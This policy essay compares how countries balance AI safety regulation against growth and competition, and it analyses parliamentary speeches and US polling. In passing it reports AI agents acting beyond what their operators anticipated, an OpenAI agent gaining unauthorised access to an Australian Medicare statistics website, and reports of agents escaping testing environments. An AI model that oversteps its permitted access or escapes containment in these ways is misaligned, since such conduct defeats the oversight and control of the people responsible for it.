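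Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, rejected the idea that the country had to choose between innovation and safety. "Too often, we think of these as involving trade-offs," he told members of both houses in February 2026, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, asked which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before anyone used it. Narayan cited the conditions that data law sets for automated decisions, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

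The policy involves a trade-off, even if the minister didn't call it one. Companies avoid the cost and delay of prior approval, but some people may be harmed before a regulator acts. Narayan defended the policy by arguing that AI is more like the internet than a medicine. He has a point, since an official can test a drug for the illness it is meant to treat but can't test a general-purpose model for every use. The argument is weaker for a program with one purpose, such as sorting job applications.

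Some politicians want growth to count in each regulator's decisions too. In a debate in June, Lord Harper, a Conservative who served in the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator (Hansard, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to adopt principles for AI and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. A regulator would then have to consider the cost to business even after Parliament had decided that a protection was worth having.

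The tone changed after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), still began with growth. He wanted Britain to develop and benefit from AI, and not to be a country "that watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". But most of the rest was about the rapid progress of frontier models and about agents that had acted in ways their operators hadn't anticipated, including at the government's own AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority".

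Between the statement and the letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, called for a dedicated AI bill, which ministers had not proposed, along with a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee also complained that developers could pass liability on to the deployers of their systems, who are often less powerful and less able to find faults. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that other high-risk systems should need approval in advance.

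The committee accepted part of the government's language, saying that the bill should place no "unjustified burdens" on businesses and that none of its proposals need compromise growth "where it can be done safely". That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because the committee can describe any growth lost to a ban as unsafe. The government's best evidence came from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the office did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation", though it can speak only for its own field.

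In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". To show that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws, he recalled the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state had people to enforce them. The comparison also counts against his government, because the inspectors had a statute to enforce. As the human rights committee had noted, the AI Security Institute has no statutory power, and developers work with it voluntarily.

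Days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The deadline for the government's reply to the human rights committee then passed without any commitment, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the Institute.

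Britain thus kept much the same policy, but the government's main reason for it is now that the companies are abroad. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, called it "a difficult situation" that frontier technology mainly comes from the United States and China, according to LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks*. This argument is about jurisdiction and has little to do with cost. It is strong against rules on how developers train models or use them internally, because British inspectors can't enter a laboratory in California, but weaker against rules on products sold in Britain, since the EU already regulates foreign sellers in that way.

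### What the growth estimates can support

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, cites OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee equates this with up to £38 billion of extra output each year. The bottom of the range would be worth about £12 billion.

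Neither figure measures the cost of a rule. If safety rules reduced the gain by a hypothetical 5%, Britain would lose between £0.6 billion and £1.9 billion of each year's extra output. A minister who cited the full £38 billion as the cost of a rule would be assuming that the rule stopped British businesses from using AI at all.

The size of any loss would also depend on the rule. Most of the productivity gain would come from ordinary businesses and public services, so a burdensome duty on every employer or hospital that uses AI could reduce that gain noticeably. A duty on a handful of foreign developers to report incidents would hardly affect it, unless they responded by withholding their models from Britain. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards and thinks that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, but it too starts with "the prize" of growth before discussing the danger.

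### Australia and Canada give up their plans

In 2024, Australia's Labor government planned to go further than Britain and proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. These would have required companies to test their systems, keep records and let people challenge the results. The government's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, did not include the guardrails. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the plan's aim is an economy that is "more competitive, productive and resilient".

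Observers disagreed over how final Australia's decision on mandatory AI guardrails was. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, by the Australian academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), calls it "a major reversal". *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, by the journalist Johnson (2025), says both that Labor had "dumped" the guardrails and that it had paused work on them. Johnson thought business had got what it wanted and unions had got something too, because the plan puts workers at the centre of the spread of AI. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison, confirms that there will be no separate AI act and describes the light-touch approach as "seemingly designed" to speed up investment and innovation.

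The government's stated reason was different. The plan, as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, relies on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", and a new AI Safety Institute is to monitor and test AI. This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about growth. If existing law already makes companies test high-risk systems, the guardrails would have added little cost. Both arguments could be right only if any large extra cost came mainly from duplicate paperwork. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had sensibly recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law.

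In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) dates the intrusion to June. The intrusion is imperfect evidence that Australia needed the guardrails on top of existing law, because rules for AI in Australian high-risk settings might not have covered an American developer's agent that nobody in Australia had deployed. It better supports duties on frontier developers, preferably in the country where the developer works.

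Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill called C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a term that South Korea borrowed from it, according to Park. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and the parliamentary session ended. It lapsed, as unfinished government bills do when a session ends.

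Park lists the lapse of Canada's AI bill first among the events he takes as signs of a global move towards lighter regulation. The lapse is poor evidence for that, because no one in Parliament voted the bill down on grounds of cost. The new government's decision not to revive it is better evidence. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Critics of the old bill included rights groups that thought it protected people too little, and such groups later objected to how the government consulted the public on its new AI strategy.

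### Catching up in Japan

Japan passed its AI promotion act in May 2025. In its official outline, the government gave two reasons for the act: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. Park describes the act as "soft law" that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms and contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved.

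The case for voluntary guidance is that officials can change it quickly and that companies don't delay products for fear of a fine. It works if companies follow it without the threat of penalties. Large Japanese companies may well do so because they deal with the same ministries year after year, but a foreign company with no office in Tokyo has less reason to. If a Japanese developer spends 20 million yen on recommended tests and its foreign rival spends nothing, the voluntary approach puts the domestic company at a disadvantage that a binding rule for all sellers would not create. A country worried about its own industry could therefore have reason to prefer penalties.

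People who argue that their country is behind also tend to overestimate how much a delay would widen the gap. Suppose a country's developers are 12 months behind the leaders and the government makes them wait three months for a safety test before each release. If they work on the next model during the wait, the gap will grow to 15 months and stay there. It would keep growing only if the wait stopped their research or cost them the revenue that pays for it, which is a real danger for a small company with one product. If foreign models had to pass the same test before sale in the country, the gap in that market would stay at 12 months.

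The argument also leaves unclear when regulation should begin. A government that postpones rules until its industry has caught up should be able to say what counts as catching up, such as domestic companies holding a certain share of the market. American politicians meanwhile argue that the United States can't risk rules because other countries might overtake it. If both the leader and the countries behind it can make the argument, a country's position in the race can't determine whether it can risk safety rules.

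South Korea has also wanted to catch up. Park mentions its "AI G3" agenda, which aims to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. Yet Korea passed a binding law with fines, though it later softened it. Japan and Korea shared the same ambition but chose different policy instruments, so ambition alone can't explain their choices.

### India and the cost of waiting

The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, leave the regulation of AI applications to the authorities for each sector. Park quotes their conclusion that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". The guidelines base this on "the current assessment of risks" and on existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime. Much like Australia's, this argument is about need and doesn't mention burdens on industry. But the guidelines also include a principle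 closer to the cost frame, "innovation over restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution if other things are equal.

India's reasoning depends heavily on enforcement, and the guidelines call for existing law to be enforced promptly and consistently. A person wrongly denied a loan by a lending program gains little from a consumer law if the case takes ten years.

Narayan attended an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and described it to the Joint Committee on Human Rights a few days later. He said the discussion there was less about building enormous models than about small ones that could run on the devices of billions of people in "conditions of economic deprivation". He also reported talks with the Indian government about child safety and violence against women. This is a visiting minister's impression, and he welcomed the change in focus because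 he preferred to discuss present harms. Still, it suggests that the development argument can be more persuasive than the growth argument because the people it is meant to help are poor.

A hypothetical program for detecting tuberculosis in districts without doctors would find 1,000 cases a month that would otherwise be missed, but a fault would also harm 100 patients a month through wrong results. A three-month test would reveal the fault and let the developer correct it, but waiting for the test would leave 3,000 cases undetected. If a missed case and a wrong result are equally bad, the correction would take 30 months to make up for the delay, because it would spare 100 patients a month. A government might reasonably let the program start at once and test it while it is in use.

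In this example, the delay harms patients. The cost frame is about burdens on national industry, so someone who opposes the test for the patients' sake is not using it. The two arguments are easy to confuse because a start-up that wants to avoid the test can also talk about the patients. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a different product, such as a program that only helps a lender refuse loans more cheaply. The argument about patients would not support exempting that program.

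### Sovereignty on both sides in Brazil

Brazil is closer than India to a general AI law. The Senate approved Bill 2338 in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies was reviewing it when Park wrote his article. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and gives the people they affect rights such as the right to an explanation.

Sovereignty can be an argument for or against such a bill. An opponent can point out that large foreign companies have already paid to comply with European law. Suppose Brazil adopts similar requirements for hiring software. An American company that sells in Europe translates its existing compliance file for 10,000 euros, while a Brazilian start-up that has never sold abroad spends 200,000 euros on a new one. The law would then strengthen the foreign company, although both face the same requirements.

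Supporters of the bill can answer that foreign companies dominate the market anyway, and that without a law Brazilians must accept whatever those companies decide. Brazil could also write requirements that suit its own conditions. For example, a rule that hiring software must work fairly for people who write in regional varieties of Portuguese would probably cost a local company less than a foreign one, because the local company already has such customers. Supporters gained another argument in July 2025, when the US government opened a trade investigation into several Brazilian policies, including some on digital trade. Politicians could then present digital rules as something a foreign power wanted to prevent. Appeals to sovereignty don't settle whether the bill would protect Brazilian applicants.

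Other developing countries have adopted AI rules while pursuing development. Peru's 2023 AI law promotes AI "for the economic and social development of the country", as Park translates its title, and detailed regulations under it took effect in January 2026. Vietnam passed a general AI act in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Neither law has been in force long enough for its cost to local companies to be clear.

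British ministers now also cite sovereignty, but as a reason to spend money. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan says in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced support for chip design and British AI companies. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* lists £60 million for a fund that supports such companies and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The government also plans a laboratory to defend against new diseases, using £100 million of its own money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two American companies could therefore provide as much as two thirds of the laboratory's money, although the package is partly meant to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries. British governments may find it harder to impose costly duties on companies that help fund the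 state's safety work.

### Development and security in China

In its 2023 rules on generative AI, the Chinese government commits to giving equal weight to development and security. Treating the two as joint aims lets an official support a rule without seeming to oppose industry. Park lists four sets of Chinese rules on particular uses of AI, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, generative AI, and the labelling of AI-generated content. A group of Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park considers its adoption unlikely.

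Chinese officials evidently consider the cost to companies. The first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them to take effective measures to improve both, and no longer covered research that companies don't offer to the public. These changes made the rules much easier to follow. No opposition party campaigned for them and no legislature voted on them in public, so outsiders can only guess how much cost, lobbying by companies, or doubts that anyone could comply with the draft influenced officials.

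Researchers can't compare how popular the cost frame is in China and in a democracy by counting speeches. If few Chinese politicians publicly complain about the burden of AI rules, they may not see one, or they may discuss it in private. The Chinese word *anquan* also complicates the comparison because it means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of faulty software, political content or both.

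### A comparison of ten jurisdictions

Laws are easier to compare across countries than governments' motives, because readers can check what a law requires, whom it binds and when it takes effect. A statute may give no reasons, and governments write press releases to attract favourable coverage. The amount of AI-specific legislation also doesn't measure how well a country protects people, because a country without an AI law may still have strict rules on data, discrimination or medical devices.

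The last column of the table lists the main opponents of the instrument each jurisdiction chose. The official texts from Japan and India name no opponents.

| Jurisdiction | Main version of the frame | Feared rival | Instrument chosen | Chief opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Race and patchwork | China | Preemption of state laws, attempted but not passed | State lawmakers of both parties; consumer and civil liberties groups |
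| European Union | Simplification and double regulation | United States and China | Delay; partial exemption for machinery | Digital rights groups; labour organisations; ten governments on the wider exemption |
| South Korea | Promotion before regulation; catching up | United States and China | Guidance that narrows a binding law; grace period | Civil society coalition; National Human Rights Commission |
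| United Kingdom | Growth; lately also sovereignty | The EU's rules in 2023; now foreign suppliers | Guidance through existing regulators; voluntary testing | Parliamentary committees; privacy campaigners |
| Australia | Growth | Other places to invest | Existing law in place of mandatory guardrails | Some legal scholars |
| Canada | Growth | No single country | None after the bill lapsed | Rights groups |
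| Japan | Catching up | Leading AI countries | Guidance without penalties | – |
| India | Development | No single country | Guidance; existing law | – |
| Brazil | Sovereignty, for and against rules | Foreign technology companies | Binding bill, not yet law | Technology companies and other business groups |
| China | Development and security as joint aims | United States | Binding rules for particular uses | No open party contest |

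### Which explanations have evidence

A common explanation for strict AI regulation is that a country has no large AI companies to protect. This is plausible for the United States and Europe but doesn't fit the other countries well. Practice Source's *AI regulation and human rights* makes a version of the argument, connecting the American approach with corporate-driven innovation and the European one with the lack of a dominant technology sector. But Australia gave up its guardrails despite having no world-class AI company, while Korea passed a general law even though it has large technology platforms.

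National wealth doesn't explain the pattern either. Vietnam and Peru have general AI laws and Brazil is considering one, while much richer Switzerland and Singapore prefer rules for particular sectors. Park observes that countries leading AI development have mostly avoided general laws, which is true of the United States, China and Britain. Leaders may avoid such laws to protect their industries, or countries without them may be more likely to become leaders, and a list of countries isn't enough to tell which. Most of the laws are also too recent to have determined which countries lead.

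Institutional explanations have better evidence, because in several countries one can trace how institutions affected the result. The end of a parliamentary session stopped Canada's bill. Korea's science ministry could narrow a statute through guidelines without another vote. The patchwork argument is strong in the United States because American states have passed their own AI laws. Federalism alone doesn't produce this argument, since Australia, Canada, India and Brazil are also federations and their AI debates have taken other forms. Institutions better explain which instruments a government has than why it wants lighter rules.

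There is some evidence that foreign pressure played a role in Korea, where officials took American requests seriously partly because they feared a trade dispute. In Britain, such pressure is only suspected. At the February hearing, Lord Rook mentioned rumours that Britain's wish for a technology agreement with the United States was weakening its work with other countries. Narayan replied by listing the governments he had met. Canada's bill lapsed a month before Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, so his speech can't have caused the bill to lapse.

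The incidents of 2026 clearly changed what British ministers said. Narayan spoke of overlaps between innovation and safety in February and called safety the overriding priority in September. His statements refer to the summer's events. The effect on legislation is much less certain, because Britain still had no frontier AI law by the end of November.

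## Which parties and voters accept the cost framing

Ministers speak for whole governments, so their statements reveal little about which parties and voters share their view of AI rules. The broadest evidence on parties comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who studied speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments. Most evidence on voters comes from American polls, and the answers depend heavily on what a pollster asks people to give up.

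### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, focusing on plenary debates in lower houses. They searched for words related to AI and automation and found 19,411 candidate speeches. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then classified 5,317 of these as being about AI and work, or about one in 285 of all the speeches collected.

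The model could label each speech with up to two diagnoses and two responses. The diagnoses were that AI threatens workers and that it offers an opportunity. The responses fell into four groups.

| Response | Examples | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, public AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, a say for workers, bans | 21.8% |
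| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Political economists had expected parties to argue mainly about how to compensate the losers from automation, which parties have hardly done so far.

The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human coders. The model and the lead coder agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches. The model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels, was 0.89 for diagnoses and 0.88 for responses. When a second coder labelled 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, agreement on the subject fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors of this size could hardly reverse enablement's lead over regulation, but they could noticeably change a share as small as 2.3 per cent. The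 researchers also withheld each speaker's party from the model, though many speakers probably reveal it in what they say.

The 55.2 per cent does not measure the cost frame, because a member who asks for money for AI research has not complained about safety rules and may want both the funding and the rules. The regulation category is also mixed. In an exploratory topic analysis, Chueri and Törnberg found that 36.1 per cent of it concerned copyright and the creative industries, and 23.7 per cent concerned rules compatible with innovation, which could include calls for lighter rules. Only 13 per cent dealt with human oversight, platform work and software that manages workers, or roughly 150 mentions in 33 parliaments over more than three years, given the number of compensation mentions they report.

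Speakers raised competition when discussing both the opportunities and the threats of AI. Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 per cent of what they said about opportunity, and falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8 per cent of what they said about threats. A speaker who fears falling behind may want fewer rules, but the model would still classify the speech as one about a threat.

### Where the party families stand

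Chueri and Törnberg sorted parties into seven families and estimated how often each used a diagnosis or response, allowing for differences between countries and years. The percentages in the table are shares of speeches with at least one clear diagnosis. A speech can contain both diagnoses, so the percentages may not add up to 100.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
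| Radical left | A threat in about 90%, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives | An opportunity in 80 to 86%, a threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
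| Radical right | Much the same, with threats slightly more common | Enablement and investment |

Party families differ much more in what they say about AI and work than in how often they discuss it. Social democrats are in the middle because they usually ask for regulation when they describe a threat and overwhelmingly ask for investment when they describe an opportunity. A social democratic minister who wants AI in hospitals and a colleague who wants limits on software that monitors nurses can therefore both represent their party's position.

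Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition parties were more likely to emphasise threats and favour regulation. The difference remained after adjustment for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between families. Governing parties are held responsible for economic growth and are often trying to introduce AI in public services. Britain's Labour Party fits the pattern because it promised a frontier AI bill in opposition and has yet to introduce it in government. But the comparison doesn't show that taking office changed parties' views.

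The study covers the United States, Japan, India, Brazil and much of Europe, but omits China and South Korea. Readers therefore can't use it to tell whether left and right differ in South Korea, where both main parties backed the AI Framework Act. It also leaves out committee hearings, where legislators discuss a rule's details and industry witnesses testify about its cost. A party's position on AI at work may also be a poor guide to its position on frontier duties, since a conservative who welcomes AI in offices can still fear a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

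### Why the radical right was a surprise

In parliament, radical-right parties talk about AI much as conservatives and liberals do, even though they have reasons to campaign against it as a threat to jobs. Before the recent boom in AI, political scientists had repeatedly found that workers whose jobs were exposed to automation were more likely to support these parties. The parties also claim to defend ordinary workers against distant elites, which for European factory workers could include the owners of American technology companies.

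Chueri and Törnberg explain this by the arguments a party already uses. A nationalist party can easily call for technological strength and warn that the country is falling behind, but rules that give unions a say over workplace software fit less comfortably into its usual programme. By this explanation, the cost framing would also appeal to the radical right, which could present a burden on national industry as a national grievance.

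There are other possible reasons. Many of the earlier studies concerned industrial robots, which replace factory workers, whereas chatbots mainly affect office workers, who are less likely to vote for the radical right. Voters who fear for their jobs may also choose these parties for their views on immigration, in which case the parties have little need for a policy on automation. If AI begins to cause visible job losses among their supporters, these parties may change their position quickly, and the paper also says that the structure it found could change.

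### The European Parliament in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated how to govern AI internationally. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that members mostly agreed on international cooperation but disagreed about regulation within the EU. The disagreement was mainly about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had withdrawn the year before.

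Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-regulation by the companies and called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak drew a comparison with phone chargers. If one explodes in someone's house, she said, "we never call it innovative. We call it cheap, dangerous junk", and the manufacturer pays for the damage.

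Her comparison counters the cost frame because it drops the word "innovative" and focuses on the householder. The manufacturer still pays, but the expense is presented as the result of a defect instead of a burden on industry. The comparison is a weaker argument for the directive than it sounds, though, because the EU's revised product liability law covers injuries and damage of that kind anyway. A wrongly rejected job applicant would have been a less vivid but better example.

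Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, said that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She argued that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the world's rules for it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports her view that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, though parts of the Act are not yet in force. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, responded by citing reports of AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Their arguments address different problems, European competitiveness and the danger of escaped agents, so neither rebuts the other.

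The centre-right was not united against strict rules. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market and liability requirements. If American and Chinese companies must pay for the same tests, the tests don't put European companies at a disadvantage, so a politician can accept the cost framing and still support them. This may partly explain the broad agreement on international rules, as may the fact that a distant treaty imposes no costs yet.

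Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant. This is another reason not to judge a law's prospects from parliamentary speeches.

The October debate broadly matches the pattern in the national parliaments, except that the Socialists supported regulation more clearly. Liability is an easier subject for them than AI at work, where they also want to be the party of modernisation. Soares quotes no one from the radical right or the Left group. The European Conservatives and Reformists, a group to the right of Voss and Kokalari, had supported the Omnibus earlier in the year. The group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push* welcomed it as a step in the right direction that still fell short of what Europe needed in the "global AI race".

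### What voters choose when a question names a price

Pollsters have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and faster development in several ways. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of likely voters, has the plainest version: "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety beat innovation by 76 per cent to 12, and 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety. The question mentions no downside to safety, so respondents could choose it without giving anything up.

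Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent would not. Quinnipiac asked about one specific, reasonable-sounding rule, which is easier to support than choosing between two good things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that people favour safety more when it involves a tradeoff.

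Other polls name a foreign rival. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 80 per cent would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, in a question that didn't mention China. The results are almost identical, but they don't isolate the effect of naming China, because the earlier question, from December, also mentioned risks to the United States, which strengthened the case for caution as well as the case for speed.

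The result was much closer when Politico asked about a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split over whether to slow down if the country might fall behind, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 per cent of people in the same poll favoured pausing development and 31 per cent favoured continuing. On the right, the margin was only 44 to 40. A pause is far more drastic than a safety standard, which could explain much of the drop in support, whether or not people were thinking of China.

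The polling company Change Research put the race argument to voters most directly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. Support was weaker among Republicans, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

The table gives the details of these polls. Quotation marks show words that the pollster published; the rest is summary.

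| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% to 20% (rounded) |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead might go to China | Majority for stricter rules |
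| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting public interests or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% to 31% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% to 9% |

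The summer's incidents with AI agents and Amodei's call for a slowdown probably increased the demand for caution in several of these surveys, which came just afterward. But those events can't have created it, since Fox found similar demand in December and May.

An "even if" question also doesn't measure what people would sacrifice. Someone who doubts that safety tests would let China overtake the United States can accept the condition without feeling any loss. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought that the country had to develop it faster than China. Those wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large. Change Research likewise found majority support in March 2025 for keeping the lead. Many voters thus agree that the country should stay ahead of China but reject the conclusion that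 this requires weak rules.

Republicans accept the cost framing more than Democrats do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Republicans in the same poll gave more weight to economic growth and to competition with countries like China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was highly important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

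### What experiments show

A randomised experiment measures the effect of a frame better than a comparison of polls, because poll questions differ in more than one respect. Suppose a researcher divides 3,000 people at random into three groups and asks them all whether makers of hiring software should have to test it for age discrimination. She first tells the second and third groups that the test costs 200,000 euros and takes three months. She also tells the third group that foreign rivals can sell untested software in the meantime. If 85, 75 and 65 per cent say yes, mentioning the cost and delay has reduced support by ten points, and mentioning foreign rivals has reduced it by another ten. She could tell a fourth group how many people the software wrongly rejects, to see whether support recovers.

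Experiments of this kind on AI rules are scarce. The closest one on the race argument is a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, which asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The proportion who wanted policies for developing AI as fast as possible rose to 33 per cent. The project calls this a 14 per cent increase, which presumably means 14 percentage points, from 19. Half still wanted limits on development. An effect of that size would matter in a close vote, but everyone read the same argument, so there was no comparison group. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed which answer the pollster wanted. Respondents also heard no opposing argument, whereas in a real campaign they would.

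Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger and better experiment on a different question. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose proposals that aimed at safety roughly 56 per cent of the time and those that aimed at innovation 44 per cent, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect.

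The gap was far smaller than the 61 points in Fox's May poll, partly because people were weighing three features at once. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. The experiment measured which proposals people like after reading a balanced account of benefits and risks. No proposal stated a price or mentioned a foreign rival, so the results don't show how people would respond to a politician who says a rule will ruin domestic companies.

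The study also found that people's position on the left or right made no difference to which proposals they preferred, although it clearly divides the parties that represent them. In the same study, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most members of parliament belong to that group, as do the business people who lobby them, so politicians may overestimate how many voters share their concern for innovation.

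Other research provides less evidence about the effect of the cost frame. An early experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* asked some Americans to rate their own country's AI research and others to rate China's, and found that respondents underestimated both. The experiment did not include any argument about regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that support for legal rules depends largely on whether people think existing policy goes far enough. This is a correlation in survey answers, so it can't show whether a message about cost would change anyone's mind.

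### Why majorities may not get a law

A legislator cares how many voters support a rule and how many would change their vote because of it. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 voters, 760 want a safety rule and 120 don't. If one supporter in 50 and one opponent in eight would change their vote over the issue, backing the rule would gain the legislator about 15 votes and lose about 15, despite the majority of 640 in favor. Most supporters will never hear of the bill, while the opponents may include a company that would pay for the rule and can hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and follow the bill through every committee.

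How much AI regulation affects people's votes is uncertain. In a May Fox News poll, 77 per cent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But voters who call the issue urgent when a pollster asks may still choose a candidate for her position on prices. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) found that 71 per cent of primary voters wanted regulation, compared with 50 per cent of non-voters. This is some evidence of strong feeling among primary voters, who can end a politician's career and so have influence out of proportion to their numbers. But primary voters tend to have firm opinions on most subjects, and the result doesn't show that they would abandon a candidate over AI.

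Politicians can also respond to worries about AI without passing a safety rule. The Los Angeles Times noted that data centres were prominent in some of the main races before the American midterm elections. A candidate can oppose a data centre because of its effects on the neighbourhood without addressing what the models inside it do. Job losses are another common worry, and worker training is a popular answer in parliaments because it places no requirements on AI developers.

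Supporters of regulation disagree about who should do it. In the December Fox News poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress. A bill that gives the job to any one of them can disappoint most people who want regulation. Stopping a bill takes less agreement. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state laws even though they disagreed about what should replace those laws.

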